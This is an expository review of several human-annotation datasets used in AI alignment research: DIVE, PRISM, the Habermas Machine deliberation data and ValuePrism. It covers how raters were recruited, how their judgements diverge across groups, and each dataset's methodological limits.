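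DIVE balances its raters more carefully than DICES-350 did. Rastogi and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 combinations of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. After quality checks, 637 raters remained. Each judged about 50 pairs in 37 minutes on average and was paid $22.50. They used five-step scales to rate how harmful they found the image and, separately, how harmful others would find it, and they could explain their answers in writing. DICES doesn't have the graded scale or the comments.

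Agreement was again low, at 0.24, and the differences between groups were again modest. A randomly chosen Black rater gives a higher score for personal harm than a randomly chosen white rater 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure for women compared with men is 55%. Both gaps shrink, to 53% and 52%, when raters estimate the harm to others rather than to themselves.

The most cohesive groups differed from those in DICES. Black raters from Gen Z had a group association index of 1.39 and Black millennials 1.30, and both results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. White men, who stood out in DICES-350, scored only 1.02. The images, questions and raters all changed between the two studies, so it is unclear which of these caused the difference, but a group's cohesion on one task does not reliably predict its cohesion on another.

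Small gaps between groups can still change decisions. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each panel's scores. Of the 450 pairs in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latine or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panel usually passed as safe. Panels of White raters did not flag 17 pairs that the other panel flagged.

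DIVE seems to reverse the pattern in DICES-350, where experts saw more bias than the crowd did. In DIVE, raters trained in safety policy and two automatic safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, missed many of the biased images that the diverse raters considered harmful. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that existing safety checks overlook some kinds of harm.

The choice of images weakens that conclusion. Each pair already had six judgements, one from the contestant who submitted it, who by definition considered it unsafe, and five from policy-trained raters. Rastogi and colleagues first took pairs with three "unsafe" judgements, then pairs with two. The selection therefore favoured images that most of the policy raters had judged safe, which left many that the diverse raters could object to. The selection does not explain why the automatic classifiers also did badly on bias, so that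 part of the finding is more persuasive.

Rastogi and colleagues also had a small Google model, Gemma, rate the images. Its scores were almost unrelated to people's, with a correlation of 0.02. When the prompt told it to answer as a member of a particular group, the correlation rose to about 0.23, and the rise was similar for every group. Because the groups differ so little, the gain probably comes more from the changed prompt than from any ability to predict what a particular group, such as older Latine women, finds harmful.

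Other researchers have extended DICES-990's comparison between countries. In *DIASAFETY-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar (2025) took an English dataset of chatbot conversations that Western raters had labelled for safety, and had three people in Nigeria and three in India relabel it and give their reasons. Three people per country are too few to distinguish national differences from individual ones. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied their index to D3CODE, which has offensiveness ratings from more raters, across 21 countries. Region clearly mattered in these ratings. The index was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, and all three results remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

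## Preferences between chatbot answers: PRISM

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues asked people to score replies in their own conversations with language models, whereas the DICES raters read conversations that other people had held with a chatbot. They recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, and 1,396 of them talked to the models between 22 November and 22 December 2023. By comparison, OpenAI used feedback from 40 people to train InstructGPT. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 scored replies, and each score is linked to a detailed profile of the person who gave it.

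Kirk and colleagues won a best paper award for PRISM at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024. Sorensen and colleagues used a small part of the dataset in their work on predicting people's labels. 530 of the participants returned for *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on personalised training.

### Who took part

All participants came from Prolific. They earned £9 an hour, and the task took 70 minutes on average. Kirk and colleagues ran 33 recruitment studies, with one each for the US, the UK and Asia, and 30 for other single countries.

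Kirk and colleagues used quota samples for the US and UK, matching the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They aimed for 300 people in each country and got 386 and 341, partly because cyberattacks interrupted some participants, who came back after Prolific had given their places to others. Matching each trait separately doesn't guarantee the right combinations of traits, and the US sample still had too many white, middle-aged people. They therefore marked a smaller, better balanced selection of 230 people in the US and 243 in the UK. Samples of this size can't match every combination, because a group's share can be less than one person, as it was in one case for Black women aged 18 to 24 (0.83).

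Elsewhere the researchers capped each country at 100 places and balanced men and women where they could. Participants had to be fluent in English and, according to their Prolific profiles, to live in the country where they were born. Few people outside Europe and North America met both conditions. For example, all 6,584 eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa. Only nine participants were born in India and four in China, and 47 of the 50 from the Middle East were born in Israel. Overall, about 65% of participants were white and 59% had a university degree.

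About 99% of the text in PRISM is in English. Researchers can use the dataset to compare English-speaking Chileans with English-speaking South Africans, but they can learn little from it about Chileans who would rather talk to a chatbot in Spanish.

### From survey to conversation

Participants started with a survey about their background and their experience with chatbots. They described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because no fixed list would suit every country. They also wrote a few sentences each about their values and their instructions for an ideal AI. Honesty, hard work and empathy were common themes in the values, and factual accuracy and professionalism were common in the instructions.

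The participant then used a slider from "Strongly disagree" (0) to "Strongly agree" (100) to show how much they agreed that various qualities matter in a language model.

| "It is important that an AI language model..." | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| gives helpful and relevant replies | 89 | 14 |
| gives factual and informative replies | 89 | 16 |
| writes well and coherently | 87 | 16 |
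| gives safe replies | 80 | 25 |
| summarises several viewpoints | 76 | 20 |
| is creative and inspiring | 70 | 22 |
| learns from the conversation and feels personalised | 68 | 25 |
| reflects my values or culture | 54 | 26 |

The standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary. Nearly everyone wanted helpful and factual replies, but participants disagreed about whether a model should reflect their own values.

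Each participant then had six conversations, two of each of three kinds. In an unguided conversation, they could talk about anything. In a values-guided one, they chose a subject important to them, and in a controversy-guided one, a subject on which people around them would disagree. Up to four models, drawn at random, answered the opening message. The participant scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The computer stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so that earlier scores would not influence later ones.

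The highest-scoring model continued the conversation, writing two replies at each turn for the participant to score. After at least one more turn, the participant rated how well this model had performed on most of the qualities from the survey and how much each quality had influenced their choice. They then wrote some feedback.

In one record in *prism alignment*, a copy of the released data, a participant opens by asking what can be done about the inequality of wealth. One model replied, "Make it illegal for corporations to own a majority of the wealth". The participant rated their preferred model high for its writing and low for creativity, and left the questions about values blank. Their feedback was "Shorter blocks would be nice. but has to have enough info."

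Kirk and colleagues call the survey answers stated preferences and the ratings of replies contextual preferences. The two were only weakly related. Someone who had called safety very important did not necessarily give it much weight when choosing a reply. People may misjudge their own priorities, or safety may not come up in a conversation about recipes. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that a paid participant might choose an offensive model because it is more fun to talk to. Training a model on people's stated principles could therefore produce a different result from training it on their choices.

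### A slider instead of a forced choice

Many feedback projects show people two replies and ask which is better. PRISM has people score replies on a slider, which also records how strong the preference is. If one person would score two replies 52 and 50 and another would score them 95 and 5, a forced choice would record the same answer for both. Researchers can later turn scores into a ranking, but not the reverse. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good because they wanted to encourage personal reactions.

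However, scores from different people are hard to compare. Suppose one participant gives three replies 90, 80 and 70, and another gives the same replies 50, 40 and 30. Subtracting each person's average turns both sets into +10, 0 and −10. This correction is right if the second participant is merely a stricter marker. But if they thought all three replies were poor, perhaps because the models ignored their culture, it removes the difference that a study of disagreement should find.

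Kennedy and colleagues could estimate how strict each hate speech rater was because hundreds of people had rated the same reference comments. PRISM has no reference set, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether low scores reflect strict marking or real dissatisfaction. However, the ranking of models was practically the same with raw and adjusted scores.

The slider also adds some noise. Scores cluster at 1 and 100, the ends of the scale, and at 50, the slider's starting position. The researchers wrote that, in hindsight, it might have been better to ask for a ranking, with or without scores.

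### Who raises which topics

Because participants chose their own subjects, Kirk and colleagues could study what different people want to discuss. They used a language model to turn each opening message into a list of numbers, with similar lists for messages with similar meanings, and then grouped the messages automatically. About 70% fell into 22 topics, including abortion, job searches and the weather. For each topic, they used a regression to estimate how the chance of raising it varied with gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity, religion and the kind of conversation.

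The type of conversation strongly influenced its topic, as intended. Of 638 possible links tested between a personal trait and a topic, 73 (11%) were statistically significant at the 1% level, compared with about six expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. People aged 55 and over asked more about elections and travel than those aged 18 to 24. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from almost every other region.

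Some of these links are hard to interpret. Participants from the Middle East were more likely to ask about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and Israel and Hamas were at war at the time. Nearly all of these participants were Israeli and more than half were Jewish, so the regression can't separate the effects of nationality, religion and ethnicity.

On average, the traits and the kind of conversation together explained 3% of the variation in whether somebody raised a topic. Such figures are usually low for rare events, and most topics account for less than 5% of messages. Still, it would be very hard to guess from a person's demographic profile what they will ask.

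### How the rankings shift

Kirk and colleagues then tested whether different people prefer different models. They compared the four replies to each opening message in pairs, which gave six comparisons per message. A model won a comparison if its score was more than five points higher; otherwise the two tied. To keep the mix of topics even, they used 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people who had completed equal numbers of each kind of conversation.

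PRISM ranks the models from the contests using Pairwise Rank Centrality, which works like a random walk among the models. The walk can start at any model. At each step, it picks a challenger at random and moves there with a probability equal to the share of contests the challenger has won against the current model. A model's score is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run. If there were only two models and one won 75% of their contests, the walk would spend 75% of its time at that model.

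Rankings varied by type of conversation and by region. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and worse in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, Meta's smallest Llama 2 model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa.

The regional results are weaker evidence than the results by subject, which rest on about 2,200 conversations of each kind. Only 60 participants were born in Asia. When Kirk and colleagues drew repeated random samples of 100 participants, the ten best models scored about the same, and each pair of models was compared only about 14 times. A shift of seven places in an even smaller group could easily be due to chance.

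The models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking is only of historical interest. It differed from the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous replies. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr did better. The researchers suggest this is partly because Chatbot Arena's visitors bring more coding and practical tasks, whereas PRISM's participants were instructed to discuss values and controversies.

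Scores also varied with the form of the reply. Kirk and colleagues instructed every model to keep to about 50 words, so that length would not sway participants or tire them, but replies averaged 89 words. Each extra 100 characters was associated with a score about 2.7 points higher, which may have put models that kept to the limit at a disadvantage. But the regression did not control for which model wrote the reply, so better models may have written longer replies. Lists were associated with scores about 7 points higher, and refusals with scores about 9 points lower. Together, the measured features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

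When at least one model refused to answer, participants chose a model that hadn't refused 73% of the time. This is weak evidence that they disliked refusals, because choosing at random would give 75% when one of four replies is a refusal.

The word limit also makes PRISM a poor guide to how people judge long answers, such as essays or detailed explanations. A separate technical cap on length cut some replies off mid-sentence.

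### Who chooses the model for everyone else

Developers usually collect feedback from a limited group and then release the model to everybody. To simulate this, Kirk and colleagues drew a random panel of US participants, picked out the model it scored highest on average, and calculated how satisfied the whole US sample would be with that model. They repeated this many times with panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people drawn from the whole sample. They also tried panels of 100 made up only of men, only of white people, or only of people aged 45 and over.

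PRISM measured satisfaction with a model by the average score people gave it and by how often they picked it when its reply was among those on their screen.

Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the wider sample liked less. All-male panels also served the sample worse than mixed panels of the same size. All-white panels did better than mixed panels for the sample as a whole but worse for participants who were not white, so a developer who looked only at the overall average would have missed this. The UK results were similar.

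The experiment is limited because its panels chose among finished models, whereas real feedback changes a model's behaviour. Groups may also have favoured different models because they discussed different subjects, and the experiment can't separate this from a difference in taste. Finally, part of the gap could come from panel members belonging to the population whose satisfaction the researchers measured. A mixed panel included some non-white participants, whose own scores then counted towards the result for non-white people, while an all-white panel had no such advantage.

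Even the most popular model in the US sample was the participant's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared, usually alongside three others. Picking at random from four replies would give 25%. The model's share could only be lower if it competed against all 20 rivals at once. Kirk and colleagues conclude that we should not expect a single model to satisfy everyone's preferences.

The other 55% would not necessarily be unhappy with the winner, because the 45% figure ignores the size of the gap between scores. A person who scored the winner at 88 and another reply at 90 counts as preferring a different model, but would hardly mind getting the winner.

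### Few people judged the same reply

Letting participants choose the subject is also PRISM's main weakness for studying disagreement. Most people scored replies to a question that nobody else had asked in the same words, whereas every rater in DICES-350 judged the same 350 conversations. If one PRISM participant scores a reply about abortion 20 and another scores a reply about holidays 90, the gap may be due to the people, the subjects or the quality of the replies.

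Kirk and colleagues found 154 groups of opening messages that were nearly identical apart from capitals and punctuation. The groups average 3.66 messages each, so together they contain about 560 messages, or 7% of all opening messages. The three largest groups are greetings, including 60 "Hello" messages. Another group has 14 messages asking whether God exists, half of them from religious participants.

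In 40 cases, two or more people scored exactly the same reply to the same message, and their highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. The researchers compared this with 44 cases in which one participant scored identical replies, usually because two related models had produced the same text. Those scores differed by only 5.8 points on average, and the median difference was 1 point.

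This comparison is good evidence that the gaps between people's scores are not just random error in placing the slider. It is weaker evidence that people differ in their values, because many of the shared exchanges are greetings. Eight people who said hello and received the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" gave it scores ranging from 21 to 100. They probably used the slider differently or expected different things from a chatbot, since there is little in the greeting to disagree about. The clearest substantive difference is among three people who asked whether God exists and got the answer "yes". One scored it 71 and the other two scored it 17. But 26 of the 40 cases have only two raters, so even the substantive ones can't show how opinion differs between groups.

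The 5.8 points probably also understate how inconsistent people are. In almost every case the identical replies were on the screen together, so the participant could see that they matched and score them similarly. A better test would show people the same reply again on another day. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 examples from PRISM in which one person gave the same reply scores between 15 and 90 points apart. The researchers selected these examples for their large gaps, so we can't tell from them how common such inconsistency is.

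### Replies that were too alike

Participants could choose only among the replies they saw. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, argue that this hid some differences in values. In their example, some users struggling with a loss would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every model offers secular comfort, the scores cannot show who would have preferred a religious reply.

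To see how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They showed people replies written to reflect different values, and preferences varied widely within every country. They then put the same everyday requests to 21 language models. In English, the replies from nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When a model produced four replies independently, as is usual in feedback projects, only 15% of the sets included a reply that reflected traditional values. Asking a single model to write four replies representing "diverse values" raised the share to 60%.

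The problem affected PRISM even though its replies came from 21 different models. Zhang and colleagues tried four common methods of adapting a model, but none worked well for teaching it traditional or other broad values from PRISM's original replies. The same methods worked much better with the more varied replies.

They used this approach to build a new dataset, Community Alignment, which also has more overlap between raters than PRISM. It contains 233,319 comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies. Raters held about 26 conversations each, compared with six in PRISM, and explained 44% of their choices in writing. The raters come from only five countries, but they could take part in languages other than English.

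## Agreement with a group statement: the Habermas Machine data

In the Habermas Machine data, people in small groups judge statements that are meant to speak for the whole group, whereas PRISM participants scored replies to their own messages. The Habermas Machine is a pair of language models from Google DeepMind that takes several people's opinions on a public question and drafts a statement they might all endorse. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how people reach understanding through argument. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the UK.

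### One group and one question

*Habermas Machine*, a summary on the website LessWrong, describes one of the recorded discussions, in which five people considered whether voting should be compulsory, with fines for people who don't vote.

Participants first rated how much they agreed with a one-sentence position on the issue. They then had five minutes to write a paragraph giving their opinion and reasons, which nobody else in the group saw. The system turned the five paragraphs into four candidate statements. Each person rated every candidate on two seven-point scales, one for agreement and one for quality, and then ranked all four.

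The winning statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsory voting but mainly opposed it. It proposed that the government encourage people to vote without forcing them, an idea none of the five had written.

Participants then wrote private critiques of the winner, and the system used these to produce four revised statements. In this group the revisions changed only minor details. After rating and ranking the revised statements, participants chose between the original winner and the revised winner and answered a short survey. Each question took about 15 minutes, and most sessions covered three questions. Participants rated their positions again at the end of the session.

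Four of the five ended up against fines. The fifth, who had stopped contributing by the critique stage, still disagreed. The session also tested the system's parts, so each of the four candidate statements came from a different version of the system.

### How the system chooses a statement

The first model, a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, generates 16 drafts. The second, a much smaller reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each draft. This gives a predicted ranking of the drafts for each group member. The Schulze method, a voting rule, combines these rankings to select a winner. The system repeats the process four times to produce the four candidates shown to participants.

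As *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out, the system infers these preferences instead of asking for them, so a draft that the group would have liked can be eliminated before anyone reads it. People rank only the four candidates they see, and the same voting rule is then applied to their actual rankings to choose the winner.

Suppose five people rank four statements. Statement F supports fines, and N1, N2 and N3 oppose them in slightly different words.

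| Person | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | N1 | N2 | N3 |
| 2 | F | N1 | N3 | N2 |
| 3 | N1 | N2 | N3 | F |
| 4 | N2 | N1 | N3 | F |
| 5 | N3 | N1 | N2 | F |

If only first choices counted, F would win with two votes, although three of the five people rank it last. The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs instead. N1 beats F 3 to 2 and beats both N2 and N3 4 to 1, so it wins. Tessler and colleagues chose the method partly because near-copies of a statement do not split its vote, which matters when a language model writes the candidate statements, since its drafts are often similar.

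Sometimes every statement loses to at least one other. Suppose two people rank four statements ABCD, and three others rank them BCDA, CDAB and DABC. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats D, each by 4 to 1, but D beats A by 3 to 2. The Schulze method compares chains of wins, where each chain is as strong as its weakest win. The chain from A through B and C to D has a strength of 4. The only chain from D back to A is the direct win, with a strength of 3. A's chains to B and C are also stronger than theirs to A, so A wins, although three of the five people prefer D to it.

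The method uses only the order of each person's choices, so nobody gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel, and a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. An earlier version of the system combined predicted scores instead. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay by several of the same researchers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) question whether different people's scores are comparable. PRISM's sliders have the same problem.

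### Who took part

Most participants were UK adults recruited through a crowdwork platform between January and August 2023 and paid more than the living wage. This was a convenience sample of whoever was available and willing. People over 65 were underrepresented in the training sample. The researchers trained the reward model on earlier participants' rankings and the drafting model on statements those participants had rated highly.

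The researchers wrote 175 questions and had a language model generate 10,000 more in the same style. They then removed unsuitable ones, including those likely to provoke offensive comments, which left about 5,500. The data cover many divisive policies, such as privatising the National Health Service, but because of this filtering they probably include few of the subjects on which people are most hostile to one another.

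A separate sample took part in a virtual citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss policy. Such assemblies usually hear from experts first, but this one did not. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people to match the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Every group discussed the same nine questions, on subjects such as prisons, asylum, Brexit and the minimum wage.

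### The released files

The researchers published the questions and the human responses. *Habermas Machine Dataset*, a short guide to the release, lists four main files.

| File | What it records |
|---|---|
| Candidate comparisons | Each person's ranking of the statements they saw, with ratings of agreement and quality |
| Final preference rankings | The choice at the end of the process |
| Position statement ratings | Agreement with a position on the issue, before and after the discussions |
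| Round survey responses | Answers after each question, such as whether the person's view had moved |

The files need some preparation before analysis. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, reused the citizens' assembly data, which contain 344 group discussions and 2,693 statements. The field for the winning statement contains only a placeholder, so they worked out the winners from the rankings. Missing rankings are coded as −1, which could be mistaken for a very good rank. Some rows come from a control condition and have no agreement rating.

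They also cut unrelated text from 29 statements. One statement, about prisons, continued with supposed comments from participants on how well the group had worked together. Their table gives 1,720 participants, which is 344 discussions with five places each, so people are counted again for each question they discussed.

Everyone in the assembly rated the same position on each issue, so researchers can compare position ratings across the whole sample. Sorensen and colleagues, for example, use position ratings from 259 people in their work on predicting labels. Agreement ratings are harder to compare across groups because each group rated its own statements, so no more than about five people judged any one text. As in PRISM, a difference between these ratings may come from the people or from the texts.

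### Amateur mediators and private critiques

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators received instructions and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay for writing statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time.

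That is a modest lead over amateurs from the same pool as the other participants, and it is little evidence of how the system compares with professional mediators. The system's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, found the system's statements clearer, more informative and less like one person's opinion. According to the article's summary, they also rated the statements higher for perceived fairness, but the detailed results show no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

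Critiques improved the statements. In three groups of experiments, participants preferred the revised winner to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. People might prefer a revision because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran a further test in which all 245 participants wrote critiques, but the system used the critiques for only some of the revised statements. Participants ranked those statements higher than the revisions made without critiques.

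### How far the groups converged

Tessler and colleagues measure how divided a group is with a group agreement index, the gap between the percentages of members on the two sides of an issue. A group of five that splits three to two has an index of 60 − 40 = 20, and one that splits four to one has an index of 80 − 20 = 60.

The index rose by about 8 points on average. One person switching from the minority to the majority can raise it by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first set of experiments, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

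Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their index did not change. This suggests that seeing other views was not enough to make people agree more. But these participants could not reply to one another either, so the experiment does not compare the system with a conversation. It also does not show that the mediator has to be an AI. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged by a similar amount when they had preferred the human mediator's statement.

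The assembly's opinions moved in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions. The share who wanted to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted to make asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Support for encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions also grew, though the evidence for these changes was weaker. Views on rejoining the European Union did not change. These analyses were also exploratory.

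### What happened to minority opinions

Groups started out divided in 77% of discussions in the main experiments. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority grew in 20% to 26%, so opinion moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers also estimated how much weight the statements gave to each side. They used a language model to place every opinion and statement on a scale from "agree" to "disagree", then calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched each statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, which suggests that the critiques gave minorities more influence.

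This is reasonable evidence that the system did not simply write for the majority, but the measure is rough. An opinion's place on the line explained only 41% of the variation in how people rated their own positions. The measure also cannot show whether a statement kept the argument that mattered most to a dissenter. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) cites other research in which language models underrepresented minority voices when summarising deliberations, so the result may not hold for other systems.

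### Endorsing a statement without changing sides

The position ratings record what people think about the issue, while the agreement ratings record whether they accept a particular text. The two can differ, as in the following invented group. The position is "Voting should be compulsory", and the group statement says that turnout matters, that polling stations should open for longer, and that members disagree about fines. On both scales, 1 means "strongly disagree" and 7 means "strongly agree".

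| Person | Position before | Position after | Agreement with the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

All five people accept the statement because it proposes something both sides like and accurately describes their remaining disagreement. The group is still split three to two, and its agreement index stays at 20, so the last column does not show a consensus on compulsory voting.

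The real survey answers show a similar gap. After 60.3% of discussions, participants reported no change in their view, yet after 66.6% they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph. If both figures cover the same answers, participants gave both answers in at least 26.9% of cases. They may have found the group's text better written, or a fuller account of what they already believed.

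The more a participant endorsed the final statement, though, the more closely their later position followed the other group members' original positions. This fits the idea that a good statement helps people move towards the group's views, but people who were already moving that way may also have liked the statement more.

A statement might also gain support by being so vague that everyone can read their own view into it. Dong and colleagues tested this on the winning statements from the assembly. They had a language model play 30 people with different interests and judge whether concrete policies fitted each statement. They measured a statement's ambiguity by how much these simulated people disagreed.

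In groups that had started out divided, ambiguity seems to have weakened support for the statements without persuading opponents. The more ambiguous statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" or neutral ones, while the share of people who disagreed hardly changed.

However, the measure of ambiguity is only moderately reliable. In a separate test on American university speech policies, its correlation with disagreement among real people was 0.48. Dong and colleagues did not check it against real people for the British statements, and the simulated people who judged those statements included at least one American, a homeowner in Michigan.

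### Whether this counts as deliberation

Several critics argue that the system has little to do with Habermas's idea of deliberation. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), says that Tessler and colleagues misread the role of agreement in Habermas's theory. For Habermas, people who argue in good faith must be open to agreeing, since otherwise they are only trying to get their way. But agreement is not the purpose of the discussion, which can succeed without it. Habermas describes consensus as "unattainable". *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar argument by Volpe that consensus is a precondition of the right kind of discussion and not its goal.

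Palomo Hernández also objects that participants never answer one another. They privately write two short texts and judge two sets of statements. When they change their minds, they do so in response to a text selected for its predicted approval, not because another person has persuaded them. The researchers and a language model chose the questions, whereas Habermas holds that participants must be able to challenge anything, including the procedure. Palomo Hernández concedes that the system could work with questions that participants choose.

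His claim that the system fails unless it produces agreement is partly right. The voting rule always returns a winner, even if the whole group dislikes every candidate statement, so a failed attempt can be detected from the participants' ratings, which can include "strongly disagree", but not from the winning statement alone. Tessler and colleagues also say that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of a "settled disagreement" and still hold different views afterwards.

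The objection about private participation is harder to answer. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues that much of the valuable work of democracy happens through friction between people. He points out that the study did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect those they disagreed with. Two groups with the same agreement ratings could differ greatly in how willing their members are to work together.

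Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept much of this. They write that private mediation may protect people from social pressure but loses some of the trust, empathy and give-and-take of meeting in person. They consider it an open question whether a proposal needs these to last. They use "common ground" to mean claims that people accept for the purposes of a discussion without necessarily believing them deeply. The system's statements are therefore proposals for debate, not binding decisions.

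They also warn that the reward model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, which would weaken those people's votes in the simulated election. In much larger groups, they add, maximising approval could produce short, bland statements. As one remedy, they suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining these statements in stages so that people can check each step.

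The system also relies on people describing their opinions honestly. Someone who learned how it works might misstate their view to pull the group's statement towards their real view. The participants in these experiments were not making a real political decision, and the researchers do not know whether people would act in good faith if they were.

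## Values bearing on a situation: ValuePrism

ValuePrism lists the moral considerations that bear on an action, such as honesty when somebody lies to a friend. GPT-4 wrote the labels and people only checked some of them, whereas in the other datasets each label is a person's own judgement. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset's 31,000 situations, which people wrote, and the 218,000 values, rights and duties that GPT-4 attached to them.

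ValuePrism starts from value pluralism, the philosophical view that there are several distinct values, which cannot all be reduced to one. Monists hold that one core value underlies the rest. Pluralism also differs from relativism, which holds that no moral system is more correct than another. A pluralist can think it was wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings and still hold that those feelings counted for something. Sorensen and colleagues take no firm position in this debate. They want to make the values behind a decision explicit, because training a model on majority votes obscures them. ValuePrism covers conflicts between considerations that one person may find compelling, while the other datasets cover disagreements between people.

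### One situation in full

The dataset uses three kinds of consideration:

- **Values** are goods or ideals that people pursue or cherish, such as happiness or justice.
- **Rights** are entitlements or claims that people have against others or society, usually on moral or legal grounds.
- **Duties** are obligations to others or to society. They hold whether or not a person wants to fulfil them, and breaking one may justify blame.

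GPT-4 received these definitions with each situation and instructions to list every consideration people might hold, including opposing ones. For each consideration, it wrote a short explanation and a valence, which is whether the consideration supports the action, opposes it, or could do either.

When someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, for example, honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it. The explanation for honesty is that telling the truth may be better even if it hurts. A complete set looks like this one, for "Going 50 mph over the speed limit to get my wife to a hospital":

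| Type | Consideration | Valence | Explanation, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Safety | Opposes | Speeding raises the risk of an accident |
| Value | Well-being | Supports | She may need urgent care |
| Value | Respect for the law | Opposes | Society depends on rules |
| Right | Access to healthcare | Supports | She has a right to timely treatment |
| Right | Safety | Opposes | Other road users have a right not to be endangered |
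| Duty | Protect one's family | Supports | A husband or wife must see to the other's safety |
| Duty | Obey the law | Opposes | Citizens must keep to speed limits |
| Duty | Drive responsibly | Opposes | Drivers must respect others' safety |

Five considerations oppose the action and three support it, but the list has no weights, so the count doesn't show whether the action is right. A reader can accept all eight rows and still think the wife's life outweighs everything else.

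"Either" covers cases that depend on missing facts. For example, using a friend's coupon may be honest or dishonest, depending on whether the friend agreed. GPT-4 could also leave a category empty, and it listed no rights for calling your father on his birthday. On average, a situation has 3.15 values, 1.58 rights and 2.31 duties. The 97,700 values have only about 4,200 different names.

### What people typed into Delphi

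The situations come from the public demo of Delphi, an earlier model that judges whether actions are good or bad. Visitors submitted 1.3 million entries between 2021 and 2023. Sorensen and colleagues used a language model to discard entries that did not describe an action or were unrelated to morality, and removed questions with a keyword search. So many entries were toxic or sexually explicit that the researchers drew 95% of the final set from the milder ones.

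Many visitors seem to have been testing the machine. The largest group of similar situations contains 732 about stealing bread to relieve hunger. Another 77 situations are about killing or saving mosquitoes, and 68 are versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about sacrificing one person to save several. The collection is therefore a poor guide to the dilemmas people face most often.

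ValuePrism adds some variety to the field. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 datasets and traced most of them to three collections built mainly from Reddit posts and crowdwork. ValuePrism is one of the datasets independent of those collections.

### What the crowdworkers approved

In the first human check, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged every consideration for about 3,000 situations, a tenth of the dataset. They decided whether each was relevant, sensible and reasonable, and whether its valence was correct. Their instructions were to consider whether someone else could find the explanation reasonable, even if they disagreed with it. All three workers approved 91% of the considerations and 87% of the valences.

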